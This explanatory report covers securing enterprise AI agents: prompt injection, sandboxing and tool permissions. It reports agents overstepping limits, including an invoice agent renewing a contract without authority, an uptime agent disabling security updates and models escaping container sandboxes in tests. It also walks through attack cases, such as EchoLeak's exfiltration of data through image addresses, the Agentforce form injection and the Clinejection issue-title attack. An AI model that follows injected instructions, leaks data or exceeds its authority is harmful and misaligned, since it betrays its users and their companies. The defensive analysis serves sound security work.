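# Sandboxing, untrusted input and tool access: securing AI agents in an enterprise

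## Why an agent needs different protection from ordinary software

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through tools, with little or no human input between steps. Companies use agents for tasks such as checking invoices, drafting replies to customers and repairing code, which require access to company records and systems. Agents also read emails, web pages and documents that outsiders can write. Agent security is the practice of preventing harm from this combination of access and outside input. Most of its methods come from older fields, especially access control and network security, but some are new because agents fail in ways that ordinary programs do not.

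OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, explains the difference using an invoice. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order, notices anything odd and decides whether to pay or ask someone. A conventional program applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related emails, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. Companies use agents for this adaptability, but it also means they cannot list in advance every path an agent might take, so permissions that suited the old program may be much too wide for the agent that replaces it. For example, a database login is fairly safe in a program that runs the same three queries every night, but an agent that writes its own queries can use that login to retrieve everything the database will return.

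### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a payment by itself. The software around it, called the harness, connects it to its instructions, its tools and the machine on which the tools run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

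The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the local environment and, last, the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens (integers that each stand for a fragment of text), and the model generates new tokens in response. The result is either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool request.

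In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model outputs a command to print the file. The harness runs the command and adds the README's contents to the prompt after the user's message, so whoever wrote the README has contributed to the input that determines what the model does next.

Each new prompt in this loop contains the whole of the previous one, so a document the agent opened at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request and fill the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call. Codex avoids this by replacing the conversation with a shorter version that preserves what has happened so far, but this does not guarantee that the influence of a hostile document is removed.

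Codex has tools for running shell commands, keeping a plan and searching the web. Users can add more through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that connects agents to tools and data. The results from all these tools return to the model by the same route.

### Instructions and data in the same stream

Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role, and system and developer messages take priority over the user's. But the labels only indicate how much weight the model should give each item. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stresses that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. He wrote the piece because he kept meeting experienced security people who assumed they had seen this problem before.

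In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field on a web page, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries solve this problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database cannot treat the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far without distinguishing instructions from quoted text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

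Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this weakness into something measurable. They take a task *s*, a passage of data *d* and a short extra request *x*, which they call the probe. They then compare what a model *g* does when the probe sits in the data with what it does when the probe sits among the instructions:

$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

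Here *D* measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and the expectation averages over examples drawn from a distribution *p*. The score is zero for a system that just joins instructions and data together, because it behaves identically in both cases, and would be high for a system that never followed instructions contained in its data.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the researchers built a test set of 9,160 examples, each with a word that should appear in the answer only if the model carries out the probe. In one, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text to judge. The score takes the examples in which the word appears when the probe is an instruction,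 and measures the share of them in which the word is absent when the probe is data. Every model they tested fell well short of good separation of instructions from data. Rewording the prompt and retraining the models either helped little or made the models less useful.

Those models included Gemma, Phi-3, Llama 3 and GPT-4, and their scores don't indicate how a current model would do. The problem in their underlying design is less likely to be outdated. According to *ASIDE* (2025), part of the problem is that a standard model converts a word into the same internal representation whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. The paper proposes an architecture that rotates the representations of data so that the model can distinguish them from instructions, and it reports better separation scores. A parameterised query needs no such score because it keeps data separate from instructions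 by design. Training and filtering make attacks succeed less often but don't rule them out.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Researchers had mostly worried about users who typed manipulative prompts into a chatbot until Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, the attacker need not be the user or have any access to the system. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, among other targets, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

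David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in his CV, invisible to the recruiter, that tells the model to approve him. Emails, shared documents, web pages and the results of tool calls can all carry such instructions, as can images and audio if the model accepts them. Microsoft (2025) adds that a plain text file is enough for this kind of attack, known as indirect prompt injection. It reports that the technique is among the most widely used in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders report to it, and it calls the risk inherent in how modern models work.

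The damage takes two broad forms. The agent may disclose data to the attacker, or it may take actions with the user's credentials, such as sending phishing links to colleagues from the user's account. Any text in a prompt influences the output, so Microsoft does not count influence alone as a vulnerability. It becomes one when it leads to a leak or an action that the user did not intend. This distinction helps defenders because blocking a leak or a payment is much easier than preventing text from influencing the output.

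*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the underlying pattern its name, using a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. He didn't have permission to overwrite it, but the compiler did, and it wrote the output over the billing records.

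A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses. Hardy attributed the problem to how the compiler used its authority, not to a fault in its code. The compiler held authority from both its owner and its user, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The compiler would use one capability for the statistics and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output, so the debugging output could not overwrite the billing file.

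An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but it has far more authority and far more people can send it input. Hardy's remedy works because a compiler can keep the two requests separate internally, which a language model cannot do reliably. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls what the agent reads can do as much harm as one with direct access to its tools.

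*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action. A company might well grant an agent such broad permissions to save time.

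One way to limit the harm an unreliable agent can do is to run it in a sandbox, an execution environment in which something outside the agent, such as the operating system, enforces limits on files, network and processes. If the model generates a command to read a password file or contact an unknown server, the command fails, whatever led the model to produce it. A harness does not provide a sandbox by itself. A sandbox may also cover less than its owner expects. Bolin notes that the one in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. Even a strong sandbox does not prevent bad uses of permitted actions, so an agent with a working payment tool can still misuse it.

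### EchoLeak

The best-documented enterprise case of indirect prompt injection is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches a company's emails, files and chats for material relevant to an employee's question and adds what it finds to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use Copilot, but the material it adds may include an email from someone outside the company.

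In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the research group that found the vulnerability. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and the search retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions, selects sensitive information from its context and writes it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, and the request carries the information out of the company. The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

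Microsoft had defended this path with a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, a filter that removed external links, and a browser policy that restricted where images could come from. The researchers got past all three. An attacker could steal anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files the search had fetched. To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

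Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw was made public on 11 June. No customer is known to have suffered harm. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed this, Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* includes a statement from Microsoft saying the same, and the academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) lists no exploitation outside the laboratory. All three accounts rely on information from Microsoft and Aim Labs, so they are not independent findings. EchoLeak proves that the attack worked against a widely used product with serious defences, but it does not show how often criminals succeed with similar attacks.

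Ravia calls this pattern an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach what it could not reach alone, which is the same problem as in Hardy's compiler example. His firm was selling protection against this, so his claims about how new the category is deserve some caution, but Microsoft did patch the flaw. In this attack, Copilot only searched and displayed an answer. An agent that can send messages, change records or run code would have let the attacker do much more.

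### Three causes of harm

An agent's controls must cover three causes of harm. The first is an attacker's instructions, as in EchoLeak. The second is a mistake by the model when no one intends harm.

Zverev and colleagues set up a simulated email client on the model Phi-3-medium, with instructions to summarise the user's emails and never act on requests in them. In one email, a colleague named Daniel, who was planning a team-building event, asked for a reply to confirm receipt. The model called the function that sends email and confirmed. Daniel was making an ordinary request to a person, but the model treated it as an instruction to itself. A stray confirmation does no damage, but the same error might do harm if the agent can delete records. ASD's ACSC warns that vague instructions also cause mistakes when the agent interprets them in a way its user didn't intend.

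The remaining cause is an agent that pursues its assigned task by means nobody authorised. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an invoice agent discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it because invoices depend on the service. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price within the limit, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do. ASD's ACSC gives a more alarming hypothetical example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose.

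The US standards institute NIST sorts the risks a little differently in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It separates adversarial data, including data that corrupts a model during training, from backdoors deliberately built into a model, and puts harm from uncompromised models in a third category. For a company that deploys agents, it helps to divide that third category into mistakes and unauthorised means, because different controls catch them. Clearer instructions might have prevented a misreading, but they would do less about the uptime agent, whose action does serve the goal as written. The distinction is blurry, and a log of the subscription renewal might not show whether the agent made a mistake or used unauthorised means.

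The differences matter most when a company relies on a single control. In the subscription case, a filter for hostile text would find nothing because there was no hostile text, and a spending limit would let the renewal through. Careful instructions to the model help against mistakes, but an attacker's text competes with them in the same prompt. The controls that work best across all three causes restrict what the agent can do, regardless of why it tries, and they depend on knowing what the agent has access to.

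To secure an agent, an enterprise therefore first lists what the agent can read, reach and change. It then isolates the agent's code, limits the agent's access to files and the network, and handles the untrusted input that still gets in. Next, it decides which tools and credentials the agent may hold and which actions need a person's approval. Finally, it tests the controls and plans for when they fail.

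## Listing what the agent can read, reach and change

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads 2,000 customer emails a day, looks up orders, runs short Python scripts to work out what each customer is owed, and issues refunds. It has no tool for sending email, because the retailer's older software sends a standard confirmation whenever a refund goes through. Before choosing any controls, the retailer needs to know what this agent could do if an attacker misled it or it made a mistake.

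### Making the inventory

The inventory consists of four lists.

| List | What goes on it | Entries for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the agent reads, and who can write it | Customer emails (anyone); order records (staff, but also customers, who type the delivery notes); output from its own scripts |
| Data and credentials | What it can look up, and the logins it uses | The order database; a login for the payment system |
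| Actions | What its tools can change | Issue a refund; run any Python code |
| Destinations | Where it can send money or data | Customers' payment cards; any internet address a script can contact; the model provider |

Inputs are easy to undercount because text from outsiders often ends up in systems that look internal. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a flaw that researchers found in Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025. Salesforce customers can put a form on their website for potential buyers to fill in. The researchers submitted instructions through one of these forms, and when an employee later asked the agent about that entry, it leaked data about potential buyers to the researchers' server. The form let anyone on the internet write to part of a sales database that the company would probably have regarded as its own data.

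For data and credentials, the list should record everything a login permits, even if the agent normally uses only a fraction of it. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The refund agent has the same problem if its lookup tool accepts any order number. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of how agents change attacks on web services, points out that a tool for retrieving orders still needs to check whether the caller may see the particular order. The tool must make this check itself, using a customer identity supplied by the mail system, because someone could manipulate the model into supplying another customer's identity.

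Each action needs its own line, even when one service offers several. OpenAI notes that searching tickets, changing records and administering a service carry different risks, and that a connector that only reads data today may be able to write it after an update. The Python tool is the hardest entry to fill in because a script can do anything the machine allows, including opening a network connection. The retailer gave its agent no email tool, but the agent can still use a script to send data out of the company until someone restricts what scripts can do.

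The lists should also cover connections to neighbouring systems. In another hypothetical scenario from ASD's ACSC, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the company had added without a proper review, and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. An inventory of the ticket agent alone would not have included those agents.

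### Who runs the agent

Some entries on the lists are outside the company's control. OpenAI distinguishes enterprise-managed agents, which a company runs on infrastructure it controls, from platform-managed agents, which a provider runs for it. With an enterprise-managed agent, the company manages the machines, credentials and access controls, while the model provider runs the model and processes the data the company sends. With a platform-managed agent, the provider also runs the harness and is responsible for securing the service and isolating customers from one another. The company still decides who may use the agent, which data it may reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve an action.

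The inventory also depends on where the harness runs. A local harness runs on a company's own laptop or server and may execute commands there, so everything on that machine belongs in the inventory. The harness may still send prompts and tool results to an outside model provider. A remote harness runs somewhere other than the user's device, and either the company or a provider may operate it. In a hybrid setup, a remote harness calls a connector inside the company's network. The company is still responsible for that connector even when a provider's agent sends the request.

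If the retailer hosts the refund agent, it must restrict the Python scripts itself. If a provider hosts the agent, the retailer needs to ask the provider what the scripts can contact and what evidence it can supply. The retailer is responsible for the refund limit in both cases. OpenAI sells agent platforms, so it has a commercial interest in how responsibilities are divided, and a buyer should check its division against the contract.

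### Tracing each path from input to effect

The next step is to trace each input an outsider can write through the agent to every serious effect, and find the control that would prevent that effect. Instructions to the model don't count as a control. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many machines), requires every control to hold even if an attacker has fully taken over the agent.

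OpenAI describes a case in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent has permission to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches production.

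The refund agent has at least three paths worth tracing:

- A customer's email persuades the agent to pay a refund that nobody owes. A limit in the payment system can contain this.
- An email persuades it to look up other people's orders and send them to an outside server from a script. Nothing yet stops this.
- An email leads it to split one refund into several. A limit of $50 per refund does not stop three refunds of $40 on the same order.

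In the last case, each call is an ordinary business operation, and only the sequence breaks a rule. *The Agent in the Middle* therefore recommends checking such rules against the current state of the application throughout a task. Here the payment system would need to record how much it had already refunded on each order.

### The lethal trifecta

Tracing every path takes time, so two quick tests can help find the worst combinations first. One comes from Willison (2025), who warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving an agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send the data out. EchoLeak involved all three, since Copilot could read company files, retrieved an outsider's email and could leak data through an image address.

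Users often create the combination themselves by adding tools from different sources. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through MCP, and found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reaches private data and 89 with one that accesses the network. Only two servers had all three kinds of tool, so reviewing servers one at a time would miss most of the dangerous combinations.

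Willison's remedy is to remove one of the three. He thinks outbound communication is usually the easiest to remove, though even that takes care. In July 2026 he described a security flaw in a web-reading tool for Anthropic's Claude. The tool could open only addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already read. A researcher built a site whose links let the agent spell out private information by choosing which ones to follow, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

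The test covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*, so an agent that can delete records or pay out money may pass it. It is also hard to automate fully, because whether an agent will meet untrusted content depends on how people use it. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists ten forbidden combinations of capabilities for add-ons that agents use, including the trifecta, but its permission check covers only data access and outbound communication. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that some danger remains even without untrusted content, because an agent may carry a sensitive value from one tool to another during its normal work.

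Another objection is that newer models have made the test too strict. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios against its coding agent in July 2026. According to Willison's August account, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models in "auto mode", in which software, rather than the user, decides whether actions may proceed. An Anthropic employee suggested calling the result "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of running tests.

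Even if the 720 attempts were independent and representative of real attacks, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, someone who sent the refund agent several hundred malicious emails could succeed at least once. The attempts also shared 72 scenarios and targeted a coding agent, so they are weaker evidence about a refund agent than the total suggests. For now, it seems unwise to rely on this result to let an agent keep all three capabilities.

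### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's test to cover harmful actions. It borrows its name and form from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a policy for writing browser code that handles untrustworthy inputs. Meta's rule says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
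- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or an account balance. An agent that needs all three properties within a single context window should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that a spam message could turn against its user. The designer can remove untrusted input (A) by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove access to private data (B) by keeping it away from real data. To restrict changes and outside communication (C), the designer can let the assistant write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate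 before it opens internal systems. Communication must then stay off, because text from the web is still in the prompt.

Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

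Ayzenberg's answer preserves the rule, but applying it then depends on what counts as sensitive. Suppose the retailer removed the agent's access to the order database and let it pay any refund an email asked for, up to the limit. A designer who took B to mean private data would approve this agent, even though it would pay anyone who wrote in. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, relays Adnan Khan's account of an attack on Cline, a coding agent. The attack began with instructions in the title of an issue filed on Cline's public code repository, which were read by an AI system used to sort issues. Sorting issues may not seem sensitive, but the attack ended with compromised production releases.

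The other pairs can cause harm too. An agent with B and C but no untrusted input can still delete the wrong production data by mistake, and the uptime agent can disable security updates without an attacker's involvement. Meta says its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with A and B but not C can mislead the person who reads its output. Even if David C's recruitment system only scores CVs, a candidate can get an interview by hiding an instruction in a CV. Meta counts misinformation in a response as a lower-consequence outcome, but that classification may be wrong when someone acts on the misinformation.

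The refund agent fails both tests. It reads strangers' emails, sees private orders and can connect to the internet through its scripts. Cutting off the scripts' network access would help with the trifecta, but the agent would still have all three of Meta's properties, because paying a refund changes state in a sensitive system. Under Meta's rule, it needs a person's approval or a reliable check before it pays. The tests are useful for finding designs that need more work, but passing them is weak evidence that a design is safe.

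### Estimating the possible harm

OpenAI offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the company has enforced its controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

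OpenAI illustrates these measures with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad, because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages for people outside the company. If a person must approve each message, the agent cannot send it alone. But the agent has already read the records, and the data might leave by another permitted route, so the blast radius is larger than the approval step suggests. OpenAI gives no formula for any of the measures, so a company has to work out its own figures where it can and describe the rest.

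For the refund agent, suppose the payment system refuses any refund above $50 and allows no more than 40 an hour. Suppose also that the retailer needs two hours to notice an attack and stop it. The largest loss from improper refunds is then:

**$50 per refund × 40 refunds an hour × 2 hours = $4,000**

No refund exceeds $50, but the agent can issue one after another without a new decision, so its maximum completed effect includes the whole $4,000. Every extra hour before someone stops it adds $2,000. The retailer could reduce the loss by holding each refund for a few hours and cancelling improper ones before the money is released. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends reversible actions where possible.

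This sum holds only if the payment system enforces both limits and stopping the agent also stops the refunds. If the limits are only in the agent's instructions, an agent that an attacker has misled may ignore them. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave an access token valid, so if a script has sent the payment token to someone else, refunds could continue after the agent has stopped.

The two hours are the weakest assumption. An attacker who takes the maximum every hour is fairly easy to notice, but one who takes a single $50 refund an hour might not be. That is 24 refunds a day among 2,000 emails, or $36,000 over 30 days, which is nine times the original estimate. Limiting the total paid to any one card would help, though an attacker could use several cards.

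The sum also leaves out disclosed data. The refund limits do not slow order lookups. If the lookup tool answered one request a second, a script could collect 7,200 customers' orders in the same two hours and send them to an outside server. The retailer may recover some of the money, but it cannot undo the disclosure of names and home addresses. The disclosure could well cost more than $4,000, and the retailer should list it separately from the refund total in its assessment.

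The estimate also excludes honest customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Tighter permissions would not prevent these errors, because the agent needs no permission to refuse a refund. They would also do little to prevent improper refunds below $50. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that narrow credentials reduce the damage an agent can do but do not prevent injected instructions from steering it towards harmful actions it is permitted to take.

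### Deciding whether to use an agent

The inventory may show that the task doesn't need an agent. ASD's ACSC advises using agents only for low-risk tasks and asks organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

Most refunds follow rules that the retailer could write down. A customer could log in, choose an order and select a reason from a menu. An ordinary program could then check that the order belongs to that customer, is recent enough and has not already been refunded. The customer's wording would not affect the payment, so an injected instruction could not change it. The program could still have bugs, and people could still lie about broken goods, but the retailer could list in advance every action the program might take.

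Some customers will have a problem that is not on the form's menu, and some will email anyway. The retailer could send those messages to staff, or have a model summarise them without access to the payment system. An agent is worth its extra risk only if enough cases need its flexibility. The retailer can find that out by running the form first and counting the cases that don't fit it.

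## Choosing how strongly to isolate the agent's code

The refund agent can run any Python script the model writes, and a customer's email can influence what the model writes, so the scripts need a sandbox. The retailer has to decide how strong to make the boundary, how much of the agent to put inside, and how long to keep each sandbox before destroying it.

### Why checks in the harness are not enough

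A harness can inspect a tool call before running it. If the model asks to run a script called `refund.py`, the harness can check that Python is an approved command and that the file is in the workspace, the directory where the agent may read and write. Once Python starts, however, the script can open other files, contact a server or launch more programs without making another tool call for the harness to inspect. According to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, the harness can neither observe nor control the new process. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to call a forbidden one.

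*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox that can check each new command against a list of forbidden ones as it starts. The paper treats a match only as a warning sign, because hostile code can evade even a long list by renaming a forbidden program or including its own version of it. Wang and Zheng use the warning to tighten limits that the operating system enforces, for example by cutting off the network once setup has finished and untrusted code is about to run.

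The operating system can limit a script and everything it starts because they all depend on the kernel, the core program that controls the machine's files, memory and network. To open a file, for example, an ordinary program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Isolation methods differ mainly in what separates the agent's code from the kernel of the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs.

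### Operating-system restrictions

The lightest method runs the code as an ordinary process on the host, and the kernel blocks some of its requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, Landlock restricts which files and network ports a process can use, seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system. Several products for agents build on these features. *AgentKernel* (2026) mentions nono, which uses Landlock and Seatbelt, and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, which restricts file and network access without container software.

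Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces every rule the user can set in advance, such as which folders a script may read. A separate supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the script does, such as which address it tries to contact. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Running a command from start to finish took about 44 times as long in a Docker container as in Sandlock. A Redis database ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it. Network messages that had to go through the supervisor took about 35 microseconds longer per round trip, which is negligible for an agent that waits on a model. Sandlock also passed all ten of the researchers' checks of whether it enforced its rules, but these tested normal operation and did not include a determined attacker.

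Blocking more system calls makes the sandbox safer but breaks more software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A sandbox that must run arbitrary software therefore has to leave much of the kernel open.

The code still shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in any part of the kernel it can reach may let it escape. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks Sandlock is meant to stop. They recommend a small virtual machine for a service that runs hostile code from different customers on one computer.

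### Containers

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network. The kernel also limits how much memory and processor time the container can use. Containers are popular because the same package runs on a laptop or a server, and because many tools exist to manage them.

A container isolates code less strongly than it appears to from inside. Agache and colleagues point out that code in a container makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. The code also shares the kernel's file systems and its cache of recently read files. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that AI models have defeated this kind of isolation in tests.

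A shared kernel is also a risk when nobody is attacking. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. In one incident, an agent's ordinary file search triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, which would have stopped every container running on it. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a container shares a kernel only with others in the same virtual machine, not with the physical server.

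In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) measured how long several kinds of sandbox took to start on one server, averaging five runs of each. Docker took 572 milliseconds. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing product, so their comparisons involving Edera deserve some caution. Docker's time fell to about 380 milliseconds when they started the same server with Edera's software underneath, and Wang and Zheng's results imply about 260 on their workstation. Differences of a tenth of a second between methods may therefore not carry over to another machine.

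### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges. It receives the system calls that the code makes, handles them itself where it can, and sends a much smaller range of requests to the host. The host kernel is still there, and gVisor could have flaws of its own, but the code can no longer call most of the host kernel directly.

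In Moore and Zenla's tests, gVisor started in 684 milliseconds, about a tenth of a second more than Docker. How much it slows code down depends heavily on what the code does. A test that searched for prime numbers ran at almost exactly the same speed in both, because arithmetic needs few system calls. A web-server test took 220 milliseconds in gVisor and 15 in Docker.

Agents usually spend more time waiting for a model than serving web pages. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. gVisor also slowed reads of large files by 20 to 40%, which had little effect on response times in that system but could matter for an agent that spends hours compiling software.

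### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and processor features isolate the machine from the host. The agent's code can make any system call the guest kernel supports without calling the host's kernel directly. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel must still get past one of two things to reach the host: the hypervisor, which is the software that separates the machines, or the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that supplies the guest's virtual disk and network card.

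A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual features removed. Firecracker is a microVM monitor that Amazon built for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers on shared servers. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, so there is less code to attack. It cannot run Windows without significant changes. Kata Containers uses lightweight virtual machines to run ordinary container packages, so a company can keep most of its existing container tools.

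MicroVMs still depend on the host kernel. Firecracker uses it to schedule work, manage memory and pass data to the disk. Researchers also disagree about how much less of the host microVMs expose. Agache and colleagues cite research in which virtual machines used fewer of the host kernel's functions than ordinary programs did. But *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) scored Kata no better than ordinary containers on its measure of exposure, and found Kata's disk performance weak. A measure of exposure does not show how hard an attack would be, and the test is five years old, so the results are a good reason to test the version of Kata a company would run, rather than to reject Kata.

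Published start-up times for Firecracker differ by a factor of about twenty because they measure different things. Agache and colleagues report under 125 milliseconds for a stripped-down virtual machine to reach the point where it can run a program, while Moore and Zenla report 2,422 milliseconds to start a complete container inside one. Kata took 1,913 milliseconds on the second measure. Memory figures are also hard to compare because they don't all include the guest kernel. Firecracker itself adds about 3 megabytes to each virtual machine, excluding the guest kernel. *Quark* (2023) counted both the guest kernel and the monitor, and found that Kata used 184 megabytes to run a minimal container.

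A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, such as Windows or Android, and typically takes seconds to start. It uses the same kind of boundary as a microVM, and DeepSeek's engineers rate the two equally for isolation. Its advantage is compatibility, for example when an agent has to operate a desktop program. A company that only needs to run Linux scripts gains no obvious extra security from it, and QEMU's much larger codebase may even be a disadvantage.

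The table's start-up times for Docker, gVisor, Kata and the complete Firecracker container come from Moore and Zenla, and the time for operating-system restrictions comes from Wang and Zheng.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | Time to start | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, minus the requests it refuses | About 0.006 s | Rules need adjusting for each program |
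| Container (Docker) | The kernel | 0.57 s | Packages to build, store and update |
| gVisor | A smaller part of the kernel | 0.68 s | Slow for code that makes many system calls |
| MicroVM (Kata) | The hypervisor, the monitor and the host kernel they use | 1.91 s | About 184 MB of memory each; suitable hardware |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The same | 2.42 s for a complete container; under 0.125 s for the virtual machine alone | About 3 MB of memory each plus the guest kernel; suitable hardware |
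| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | The same, with a much larger monitor | Typically seconds | About 131 MB of memory each plus a complete operating system |

### What stronger isolation costs a working agent

NVIDIA advises companies to give the sandbox its own kernel, using a virtual machine or Kata. It considers gVisor better than a fully shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. It also says virtualisation overhead is often modest compared with that of model calls.

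A rough calculation supports this for a short task. If an agent makes ten model calls of 1.5 seconds each, the calls take 15 seconds. On Moore and Zenla's figures, choosing gVisor over Docker adds 0.1 seconds, or less than 1%, and choosing Kata adds 1.3 seconds, or about 9%. The sandbox starts only once per task, so these percentages fall as the task gets longer.

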